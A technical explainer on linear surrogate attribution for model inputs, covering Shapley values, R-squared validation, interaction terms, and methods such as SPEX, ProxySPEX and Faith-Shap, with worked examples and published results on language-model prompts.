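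The appeal to the axioms is weaker still for importance shares, because the axioms apply to signed values. Feature 1 has a share of 91% in both z₁ + 0.1z₂ and −z₁ + 0.1z₂, but a share of 0% in their sum, 0.2z₂, so shares are not additive. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total change, whereas shares add up to 100% for any response. In the exactly-one example, the Shapley values of 0, 0 and 0.05 correctly divide a total change of 0.05. Converting them to shares of 0%, 0% and 100% makes feature 3 look like the only one that matters.

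Putting the leave-one-out effect next to each coefficient removes much of the ambiguity. For two features and equal weights, the cases in this section look like this:

| Response | Coefficient of each feature | Leave-one-out effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both features required | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either feature enough | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly one feature present | 0 | −1 |

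Once sampling error is ruled out, a difference between a feature's coefficient and its leave-one-out effect proves that the feature interacts with others. The two can also be equal when the feature interacts, because its interactions can cancel. In the response z₁ + z₁z₂ − z₁z₃, for example, feature 1 has a coefficient of 1 and a leave-one-out effect of 1. Its effect would fall to 0 if feature 2 were removed first, and rise to 2 if feature 3 were removed instead.

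## Testing whether a linear fit is good enough

If the features don't interact, a linear surrogate is exact and its coefficients can be trusted for any purpose. Most real responses contain some interactions, so the analyst needs to know whether they are large enough to matter. The usual measure is R-squared, which is a useful warning when it is low but can be badly misleading when it is high.

### How the variance splits

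With equal weights, the variance of the response divides exactly into parts for single features, pairs, triples and so on. To see this, replace each mask digit z_i with x_i = 2z_i − 1, which is +1 if the feature stays and −1 if it goes. The exact polynomial then becomes

$$f=\sum_T c(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i,\qquad c(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{a(S)}{2^{|S|}} .$$

Over all masks, each product except the one for the empty set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Any two different products are also uncorrelated, because multiplying them gives another product with a mean of 0. The variances therefore add up:

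$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}c(T)^2 .$$

For a single feature, c({i}) is half the equal-weight coefficient. R-squared is the sum of c squared over single features, divided by the sum of c squared over all nonempty sets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion, a kind of Fourier transform, to search for interactions.

In the search engine example, c is 0.25 for the first name, the surname and the pair they form, and 0.2 for the city. The squares add up to 0.2275, of which the single features contribute 0.165, or 73%. The same calculation for two responses from the last section gives:

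| Response | Single features (R-squared) | Pairs | Triples | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂ + 0.4z₃ | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅ + 0.1z₆ | 23% | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ + 0.05z₃ | 0.25% | 99.75% | 0% | 0% |

R-squared correctly indicates that the scores in the last two rows are unreliable, but it doesn't show what kind of interaction causes the poor fit. For example, R-squared is 23% both when all five features are necessary and when any one of them is enough, because some of the c(T) differ in sign between the two cases but their squares are the same.

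### Why the test needs new masks

A regression fits some of the chance pattern in its own sample, so R-squared is too high when computed on the masks used in the fit. With d + 1 suitable masks, plain least squares fits every response exactly and R-squared is 100%, whatever the responses are.

The problem remains with more masks. Suppose a prompt has 25 sentences, the analyst uses 50 masks, and the response consists entirely of interactions, so all the true coefficients are zero. R-squared will be about 25/49, or 51%, on those 50 masks, but around −1 on new masks. A negative value means the surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average response.

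The remedy is to set some masks aside before fitting, or to use cross-validation, which splits the masks into groups and predicts each group from a fit to the others. On the held-out masks,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k(y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\sum_k(y_k-\bar y)^2},$$

where ŷ_k is the surrogate's prediction and ȳ is the mean response.

A low held-out R-squared can mean that the features interact or that the fit used too few masks. Adding masks helps only in the second case. If R-squared stops rising as the number of masks grows, the remaining error comes from interactions, or from random variation in the output if the model generates a new answer each time.

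### A fit of 99% that fails at the full input

Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to the response, and there is a bonus of 5 when all ten are present:

$$f(z)=z_1+\dots+z_{10}+5\,z_1z_2\cdots z_{10}.$$

The bonus adds only 5/1024 to each c(T). The single features account for 2.549 of the variance and all the interactions together for 0.024, so R-squared is 99%. Each coefficient is about 1.01, yet removing any one feature from the full input lowers the response by 6, from 15 to 9.

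R-squared doesn't detect this because the bonus affects only one mask in 1,024. That one is the full mask, the input the analyst wanted to explain. Held-out masks don't help, because if the analyst draws 100 masks for the fit and 100 for the test, there is an 82% chance that neither set includes the full mask. In that case, every recorded response is additive, every coefficient is exactly 1, and the held-out R-squared is 100%.

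The importance shares can be wrong too. If the bonus requires only the first nine features, R-squared is still 98% and all ten features get shares of about 10%. Shares based on leave-one-out effects would be 11% for each of the nine and 2% for the tenth.

The test therefore has to use the same kind of masks that the scores will be used to reason about. In the original ten-feature example, the equal-weight surrogate has an R-squared of only 15% on masks that keep each feature with probability 0.9. An analyst who wants to know the effect of deleting one or two sentences should test the fit on masks that remove only that many.

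Other uses need masks that keep very little of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite's scores to shorten prompts, keeping only the 2 to 16 highest-scoring sentences for questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They fitted the surrogate to masks that keep about half the sentences, so a good fit on those masks would not have guaranteed good short prompts. But they also ran the model on the shortened prompts, which is the test that matters for this use, and found that its answers improved.

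### Three direct checks

The simplest check is to remove each of the top-ranked features from the full input, one at a time, and compare the change in the model's output with the feature's coefficient. Checking the top five features takes six model runs, including one on the full input. In the ten-feature example, a single removal would expose the problem.

Removing features one at a time can miss the effect of features that substitute for each other, so the second check removes the top-ranked features together. The surrogate predicts that the response will fall by the sum of their coefficients. In the last section's example, where any one of features 1 to 5 is enough, those features have equal-weight coefficients of 0.0625 each, below feature 6's 0.1. The top five are therefore feature 6 and four of the others. Removing them lowers the response by 0.1, but the surrogate predicts 0.35. Removing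 all six lowers it by 1.1, but the surrogate predicts 0.41.

Also removing random groups of the same size shows how much of the change comes simply from shortening the input. If the ranking uses absolute values, features with positive and negative coefficients should go in separate groups, since their effects may otherwise cancel.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their version the top-k log-probability drop. They remove the k sentences with the highest signed scores and measure how much the log-probability of the original statement falls. For k = 1, measuring every sentence's leave-one-out effect on log-probability and removing the sentence with the largest effect gives the largest possible drop.

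The third check compares the ranks of predictions and actual responses across many random masks. The analyst predicts the response to each mask by adding up the coefficients of the features it keeps, then computes the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual responses across all the masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 for tracing predictions back to training data.

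The LDS can be perfect when R-squared is poor, because it uses only the order of the responses. Suppose each of ten sentences multiplies the probability of an answer by five. A linear surrogate fitted to the probabilities has an R-squared of 12%, but its LDS is 1, because the predicted and actual probabilities both rise with the number of sentences kept. A surrogate fitted to log-probabilities would be exact. The LDS also stays the same if every coefficient is ten times too large. This error doesn't change importance shares, but it makes the predicted effect of a deletion ten times too large.

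In the ten-feature example with the bonus, the LDS is also 1. Like R-squared, it needs masks from the region of interest.

### Evidence that linear fits work for language models

The sparse linear approach to attributing a language model's answer to its context comes from ContextCite. It fits log-odds with a lasso, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the lasso needed far fewer masks to fit than plain least squares to reach a low prediction error on held-out masks.

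They then tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about a single Wikipedia article) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated the responses. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the top-k drop of scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out effects. It also had a high LDS throughout. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

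These results show that the scores are good at finding the sentences a model relied on. They provide little evidence about interactions, because every competing method also gives each sentence a single score. A hidden instruction that controls the answer is also an easy case, since one sentence has nearly all the effect.

AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keeps the linear surrogate but avoids fitting a new one for every prompt. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. AT2 scores a sentence by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each head, and learns one weight per head by predicting the effects of random masks on a set of training examples. Scoring a new prompt then requires no masks. The paper reports that AT2 performs about as well as methods that use many masks per prompt, both for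 sentences in the context and for a model's own intermediate reasoning. Its justification for the linear form is that linear surrogates can reach a high LDS.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides a different kind of support. It measures leave-one-out effects for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA and compares the sum for all the sentences in a paragraph with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. The correlation was 0.97, so sentences within a paragraph seem to interact little near the full input. But the correlation would be 1 even if removing a paragraph always had half the summed effect, so it doesn't show that the two quantities are equal. HotpotQA questions also require combining facts from different articles, and a comparison within paragraphs can't detect interactions between those facts.

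Two techniques meant mainly to reduce the compute needed for leave-one-out effects also make the first direct check more practical. Reusing stored computations for the unchanged beginning of the prompt made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to score the large model's answers gave effects that correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own.

### How much the linear fits miss

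Kang and colleagues measured R-squared directly, on 10,000 random masks per input. They compared linear fits with SPEX, which adds a limited number of interactions to the surrogate. The responses were a classifier's raw score for positive sentiment in film reviews, and a measure based on the log-probability of the original answer for two question-answering datasets. One was HotpotQA and the other was DROP, whose questions involve counting, sorting or arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. The table gives the average R-squared for a selection of input lengths, using LIME or the equal-weight fit, whichever was better:

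| Task | Features per input | Linear fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

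For the shortest inputs, Kang and colleagues also fitted surrogates with all pairs, all triples and all sets of four. On HotpotQA, R-squared rose from 0.38 with single sentences to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. Because these fits use equal weights, these values imply that roughly 38% of the variance comes from single sentences, 25% from pairs, 14% from triples and 7% from sets of four. For the shortest film reviews, single words account for 84% and pairs add another 12%. The difference makes sense because a HotpotQA answer may depend on two or three facts together, while many words in a review are positive or negative by themselves.

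The narrower gap on long inputs doesn't prove that they have fewer interactions, because SPEX misses 37% of the variance for the longest HotpotQA prompts, and some of that variance may come from interactions it failed to find. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models but notes that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

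KernelSHAP did much worse than the other linear methods, with an average R-squared of −1.09 on the shortest HotpotQA prompts and −17.31 on the longest reviews. Its estimates of the Shapley values could still be accurate, because Shapley values divide up a total, which is a different task from predicting the response when some features are masked. For example, if a response is 1 when all five features are present and 0 otherwise, the exact Shapley values are 0.2 each. Used as a surrogate with an intercept of 0, they have an R-squared of −7.9 over all masks, because they predict about 0.5 for masks that keep about half the features, where the response is 0.

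In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a method that takes less computation to find interactions. They used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 features (image patches and caption words). As they added masks, the lasso's R-squared levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising. This would be expected if interactions, rather than a shortage of masks, limit the linear fit. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than the lasso.

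They also tested each method by removing the group of features that its surrogate predicted would change the output most. Removing the groups chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output considerably more than removing those chosen by the lasso. The older SPEX beat the lasso only on film reviews, because the budget of 8n log₂ n masks for n features was too small for it elsewhere. So a surrogate with interactions is not always better than a linear one when masks are scarce.

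In another experiment, the features were 96 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the response was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Butler and colleagues fitted both surrogates, ProxySPEX and the lasso, to 5,000 random masks and used each to choose which heads to switch off. On the remaining questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate at every reported level of pruning.

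### Whether the two sets of results conflict

ContextCite's high rank correlations are compatible with the modest R-squared values in the SPEX table. For the best linear surrogate, the Pearson correlation between predictions and responses is the square root of R-squared. The R-squared of 0.53 on the longest HotpotQA prompts therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation is often similar, and 0.73 would look like a good LDS even though the surrogate leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

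The number of masks also differs. Kang and colleagues used roughly 16,000 to 43,000 per input, and ContextCite used between 32 and 256. A prompt of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs of sentences, so a sparse linear fit is the only realistic option with 32 masks. ContextCite shows that such a fit can find the important sentences with few runs, while SPEX and ProxySPEX show how much more a surrogate can predict with thousands of runs.

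The ContextCite and SPEX results are not exactly comparable. They come from different models, and ContextCite deletes the removed sentences and scores one statement of the answer at a time, whereas SPEX replaces removed text with a placeholder token and scores the whole answer. Even so, the linear fits in the SPEX table leave about half or more of the variance on HotpotQA unexplained at every length. That is too much to ignore when predicting the effect of removing several sentences, but it may not matter when choosing a few sentences to read first.

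### Shapley residuals

R-squared gives one number for the whole fit, but interactions may affect only some of the features. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, presented at NeurIPS 2021, measure what a Shapley value leaves out for each feature separately:

1. Picture the masks as the corners of a cube with d dimensions. Each edge connects two masks that differ in one feature.
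2. For feature i, write the change in the response on every edge that adds feature i, and 0 on all other edges.
3. Find the function v_i on the corners whose differences along the edges come closest to these numbers by least squares. Its value at the full mask minus its value at the empty mask is the Shapley value.
4. The numbers from step 2 minus the differences of v_i are the Shapley residual.

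The residual is zero on every edge exactly when feature i doesn't interact with any other feature. To get a single score, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of the original list of changes. In the search engine example, the score is 0.5 for both the first name and the surname and 0 for the city, so only the city's coefficient holds regardless of which other features are present.

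Residuals can also be added across a group of features. The residuals of the first name and the surname sum to zero on every edge, so the two names interact only with each other. An analyst could therefore merge them into one feature and get an exact linear fit.

The score has limits similar to those of R-squared. It is 0.5 for each of two features whether both are necessary or either is enough. When the replacement values come from matching cases in the data, correlated features can produce a residual even if the model is additive. For the model x₁ + 3x₂ and an input with both values equal to 1, the length of each residual is twice the correlation between the features. The exact calculation also requires running the model on every mask, which takes 1,024 runs for 10 features and over 33 million for 25.

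A substitute that needs less compute is to draw, say, 50 random masks and run the model on each one with and without the feature. The average difference estimates the equal-weight coefficient, and the spread of the differences shows how much the feature's effect depends on the other features. For the first name, the differences are 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

Both methods treat all masks alike, so neither is reliable for the ten-feature response with the bonus. The scaled residual of each feature is at most 0.21, and 50 random pairs have a 91% chance of missing the bonus. Eleven runs, one with the full input and ten with one feature removed each, are enough to find it.

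## Adding interaction terms to the fit

The linear surrogate misses the search engine's interaction because it has no variable for the two names together. An analyst can add one. For each recorded mask, the new variable is the product z₁z₂, which is 1 if the mask keeps both names and 0 otherwise. The surrogate becomes

$$\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_3z_3+\beta_{12}z_1z_2 .$$

Refitting the eight responses requires no new model runs. The coefficients are 0 for the first name, 0 for the surname, 0.4 for the city and 1 for the product, with an intercept of 0. These match the exact polynomial, so the surrogate reproduces every response, and R-squared rises from 73% to 100%.

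### The same fit with different coefficients

Both names now have a coefficient of 0, although removing either from the full input lowers the response from 1.4 to 0.4. With a product term in the regression, the coefficient of z₁ is the effect of the first name when the surname is absent (z₂ = 0), which is zero.

Now subtract one half from every digit before forming the product, so that u = z − ½ is ½ for a kept feature and −½ for a removed one. The same response becomes

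$$z_1z_2+0.4z_3=0.45+0.5u_1+0.5u_2+0.4u_3+u_1u_2 .$$

The coefficient of u₁ is the effect of the first name when u₂ is 0, halfway between a missing surname and a present one. The names get 0.5 each, as in the linear fit. Other ways of coding the digits give other coefficients, although all the fits make identical predictions:

| Value for removed, kept | First name | Surname | City | Pair | Shares of the absolute total |
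|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0%, 0%, 29%, 71% |
| −½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 21%, 21%, 17%, 42% |
| −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 29%, 29%, 12%, 29% |
| −1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 26%, 26%, 21%, 26% |

In the first three rows, the single-feature coefficients are, respectively, the feature's effect alone, its Banzhaf value and its leave-one-out effect. Without interaction terms, shifting or rescaling the digits doesn't change the importance shares, because a shift changes only the intercept and rescaling multiplies all the slopes by the same factor.

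Shares computed over single features and products together are therefore arbitrary unless something fixes the coding. It is better to list the two kinds of coefficient separately, with their signs, and to state the coding and the weights. For each large interaction, the analyst can also give the predicted response for every combination of its features kept or removed, with all other features kept. For the two names, the predicted response is 1.4 with both kept and 0.4 with one or neither kept, whatever the coding.

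If a report needs percentages, the shares of variance from the earlier sections are the most defensible, because they depend on how the analyst draws the masks but not on how the analyst codes the digits.

### How fast the coefficients multiply

With d features, a surrogate that includes every pair has 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 coefficients. Plain least squares needs at least as many different masks:

| Features | Single features only | With pairs | With triples |
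|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 166,751 |

Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. For fair-coin masks coded as ±½, a single feature's coefficient has a standard error of about 2σ/√n, but a pair's has 4σ/√n, because the product varies less than the digits do. Measuring both equally precisely takes four times as many masks for the pair. (Here σ is the error that remains after adding the products, so it is smaller than in a linear fit.)

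The 0/1 coding also makes the single-feature coefficients noisy. With 20 features and all 190 pairs, their standard error is about 8.9σ/√n. This is because each coefficient describes a feature's effect when every other feature is removed, and masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2 almost never remove that many.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend KernelSHAP's regression to products of up to ℓ features. They choose the coefficients E_T that minimise

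$$\sum_{S}k(|S|)\Big(f(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le\ell}E_T\Big)^2 .$$

Under the 0/1 coding, the inner sum adds the coefficients of every set that the mask keeps whole. The weights k are the Shapley kernel, so the surrogate must match the full and empty responses exactly. With ℓ = 1, the fit gives the ordinary Shapley values.

The four Shapley axioms have natural versions for interactions, but many sets of scores satisfy them. Tsai and colleagues prove that only Faith-Shap satisfies all four and also solves a weighted least squares problem of this kind. Earlier proposals narrowed these to one set by adding a fifth axiom. Among them, the Shapley interaction index produces scores that don't add up to the total change. The Shapley–Taylor index produces scores that do, but when it includes pairs, it scores each single feature only by that feature's effect on its own.

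Their example is a team of up to 11 people. A team of s people produces s − 0.2 × s(s − 1)/2, since every pair loses 0.2 to poor cooperation, and a team of fewer than two produces nothing. The full team produces 0, so every Shapley value is 0. With pairs included, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 0 to every person and pair.

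The fit still assigns the effects of interactions among more than ℓ features to the smaller terms. If a response is 1 only when three features are all present, Faith-Shap with pairs gives each pair 0.5 and each single feature −0.17. None of the three features lowers the response, so the negative scores come from leaving out the triple. Adding the triple to the fit changes all six scores to 0.

Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. On film reviews with 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs, the Shapley–Taylor index 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. On bank marketing data with 17 features, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the index from that of the estimation method, because they estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random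 orders.

### KernelSHAP-IQ

The Shapley interaction index can also come from a regression, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show in *KernelSHAP-IQ*. For features i and j, the index averages f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S) over the subsets S of the other features, with each size of S counting equally. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates it in stages:

1. Fit KernelSHAP to get the Shapley values.
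2. Subtract the surrogate's predictions from the responses.
3. Fit the pairs to what is left. The variable for a pair is −½ if the mask keeps exactly one of the two features and 0 otherwise. The weights are the inverse of $\binom{d-4}{s-2}$ for masks that keep between 2 and d − 2 features, and a very large constant for all other masks.
4. For triples, subtract the pairs' predictions as well and continue.

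In the search engine example, the first stage gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. What remains is −0.5 when exactly one name is present and 0 otherwise, so the pair gets a score of 1. (The theorem needs at least four features, but adding an irrelevant one doesn't change these numbers.)

The four scores add up to 2.4, while the response changes by only 1.4, because the names' Shapley values already include the interaction. A final step corrects this by subtracting half of each pair's score from both members, which leaves 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. The scores before the correction match the coefficients in the ±½ coding, and the corrected scores match those in the 0/1 coding.

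The method's main illustration is a model of California house prices. For a house in San Francisco, latitude and longitude both have positive Shapley values. After the correction, latitude's own score falls to nearly zero, and the pair has a large positive score. It is reasonable to conclude that the exact location matters, but it would be wrong to conclude that latitude hardly matters, just as it would be for a name with a coefficient of 0.

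Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the regression gives the correct index for pairs. For triples and larger sets, they checked a similar formula numerically but couldn't prove it. They also tested a shortcut that fits all orders at once, which was accurate with few masks but doesn't converge to the correct interaction scores.

On models of bike rentals and house prices, both versions had lower errors than three sampling-based methods. On a sentiment model with 14 words, the staged version and one of those methods, SVARM-IQ, were the most accurate for pairs. Errors in the first stage carry over to later stages, so scores for large sets are less reliable when there are few masks.

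### PolySHAP and the effect of paired masks

Product terms can also help someone who wants only Shapley values. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, solve the same problem as Faith-Shap but let the analyst choose which products to include. They then divide each product's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|} .$$

The first name gets 0 + ½ = 0.5. If the fit uses all 2^d masks, the result exactly equals the Shapley value whichever products are included, even if the most important interaction is left out. With only a sample of masks, including products reduces the error because they explain more of the response.

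In tests on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features, adding pairs reduced the error and adding triples reduced it further, as long as there were enough masks to fit the added terms. With 60 features or more, the fit could include only a small fraction of the triples, and the gains were modest.

Pairing each mask with its complement, which Covert and Lee use to reduce variance, removes the benefit of the two-feature terms. *PolySHAP* proves that KernelSHAP with paired masks returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as a paired fit with all two-feature terms, if there are enough masks to determine every coefficient.

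When each mask is paired with its complement, adding two-feature terms to the surrogate does not change the Shapley estimates. In ±1 coding, switching to the complement reverses the sign of every digit, so a product of two digits keeps its value. Two-feature terms therefore cancel in the difference between the responses to a mask and its complement. Shapley values depend only on these differences, and with paired masks, least squares fits the differences separately from the sums.

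Products of four digits also keep their value, which explains why paired fits with triples and with sets of four gave the same Shapley estimates in the experiments, a pattern that Fumagalli and colleagues leave as a conjecture. When the masks are already paired, only triples are worth adding. The theorem also reduces the number of masks needed, since KernelSHAP with 20 features can run on 21 masks, while a fit with all the pairs needs more than 200.

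Pairing improves the estimate of the Shapley value but does not reveal interactions. For the search engine, paired KernelSHAP returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the same scores it would return for the additive model 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.4z₃. The analyst has to add a z₁z₂ term to the regression to tell the two models apart, and can reuse the recorded masks to fit it.

The paired responses can also be used to test for interactions without collecting more data. If no features interact, a mask's response and its complement's response add up to the same number for every pair. For the search engine, the four sums are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so some features must interact.

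### How SPEX finds a few large interactions

With hundreds of features, nobody can fit every pair, let alone every triple. SPEX relies on two assumptions about the ±1 expansion. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the 2^d coefficients are large. The second is that the large ones belong to small sets, of about five features or fewer. Kang and colleagues use masks designed to find these sets without trying them one by one:

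1. Draw eight random patterns of zeros and ones and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. (Combining two patterns puts a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1.)
2. Run the model on these masks and transform the responses into 256 sums. Each coefficient of the expansion enters exactly one sum. Because large coefficients are rare, many sums contain only one.
3. To identify the set behind a large coefficient, flip a chosen group of features in all 256 masks and run the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. Flipping features 1 and 3, for example, reverses the coefficient of {1, 2} but not that of {1, 3}. After enough flips, the pattern of signs identifies the set.
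4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other sums they entered, which isolates more large coefficients, and repeat.

The flips follow an error-correcting code from digital communications, so SPEX can often identify the set even when small coefficients change a few signs. SPEX uses three families of 256 masks because two large coefficients that fall into the same sum in one family will usually fall into different sums in another. It needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ d masks in total. For 1,000 features this is roughly 38,000, while there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five features.

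Whether a response is sparse depends on the coding. The bonus in the last section for having all ten features present is a single term in the 0/1 polynomial, but it becomes 1,024 small coefficients in the ±1 expansion, so SPEX would probably miss it. Kang and colleagues prefer the ±1 expansion because it doesn't amplify noise. Calculating a ten-feature term of the 0/1 polynomial means adding and subtracting 1,024 responses, so their errors accumulate. They report that an earlier algorithm for finding 0/1 terms failed in practice for this reason.

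Two examples from the SPEX paper show what the interactions add. In a HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the top three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The second example changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini got a true-or-false question about it wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This fits the explanation that the model was reacting to the wording of the familiar puzzle but doesn't prove it, since the masks only show which words act together.

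### ProxySPEX and the assumption of hierarchy

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs because it makes the further assumption that large interactions come with large coefficients for their subsets. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the sets of features with the largest coefficients, dropped one feature at a time from each set, and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. They call this the direct subset rate. For 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was always above 80%.

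A high rate is partly due to the coding. If a response requires all five of a set of features, no smaller subset has any effect by itself, but all 32 subsets have coefficients of the same size in the ±1 expansion, so the rate is 100%.

The algorithm replaces the search with a standard prediction method:

1. Draw fair-coin masks and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the responses. These are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.
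3. Convert the trees into products. A tree that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both kept and 0 otherwise is simply z₁z₂. Keep only the largest coefficients.
4. Refit these coefficients by least squares on the same masks if cross-validation shows that this helps.

About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the responses as well as the full set of trees. For 100 features, the numbers of masks that Butler and colleagues tested come to between 1,300 and 5,300, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. Fitting the trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding, but ProxySPEX was still three to five times faster overall because it needed fewer model runs.

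A response that adds 1 if exactly one of two features is present violates the hierarchy assumption. Its ±1 expansion has a large coefficient for the pair and a zero coefficient for each feature alone. Trees split on one feature at a time, and splitting on either feature alone doesn't improve the prediction, so they can overlook the pair. SPEX can find a set of features without first finding its subsets.

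### Grouping features that act together

A simpler option is to keep a linear surrogate and merge the features that interact. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) illustrates this with the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃. The features are independent with a mean of 0, and all three equal 1 in the input being explained. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1, because x₂ and x₃ share the 2 from their product. But setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 1. Shapley Sets treats x₂ and x₃ as one feature with a score of 2 and gives x₁ a score of 1.

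To find the groups, the algorithm checks whether the combined effect of two sets of features differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than a threshold. It first tests one feature against all the others at once. If they interact, it keeps halving the others and testing each half until it finds the individual features responsible. The number of tests grows in proportion to d log d, much more slowly than the number of pairs. Sivill and Flach prove that the resulting scores are the Shapley values of a game in which each group is a single player. Because the groups don't interact, a group's score is also the effect of removing it from the full input.

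Testing several features at once can miss interactions that cancel. In z₁z₂ − z₁z₃, feature 1 interacts with features 2 and 3 in opposite directions, so comparing the full and empty inputs shows no interaction between feature 1 and the other two together. Groups can also grow too large. If sentence 1 interacts with sentence 2, sentence 2 with sentence 3, and so on, the whole prompt ends up in one group with a share of 100%. A higher threshold keeps the groups small, but then some interactions remain between them. Grouping suits inputs with a few separate clusters, such as the two names in the search engine example.

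### Deciding how much detail to add

Interaction terms are worth adding when the interactions are large and few. Before fitting hundreds of coefficients, an analyst can directly measure the interactions near the full input. For ten selected features, this takes 56 runs: one with the full input, ten with one feature removed, and 45 with two removed. The interaction between features i and j is the response to the full input, minus the response with only i removed, minus the response with only j removed, plus the response with both removed.

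The selection should include features with large leave-one-out effects as well as those with large coefficients, because two features that cancel each other can have coefficients of 0.

A regression can also include just the pairs among those ten features. With 100 features in total, it then has 146 coefficients instead of 5,051, but it misses any interaction that involves the other 90. ProxySPEX is more practical when the search must cover the whole input and a few thousand runs are feasible. Testing on new masks matters even more for these fits than for a linear one, because they have more coefficients.

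The result is also harder to summarise, because two hundred coefficients are too many to read, and Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand is slow. PolySHAP divides each product's coefficient equally among its features. This restores a single ranking, but the scores are Shapley values again and no longer show which features depend on each other. A short list of effects is usually more informative than a ranking. For the search engine, the list has two entries: the first name and surname add 1 when both are present, and the city adds 0.4.
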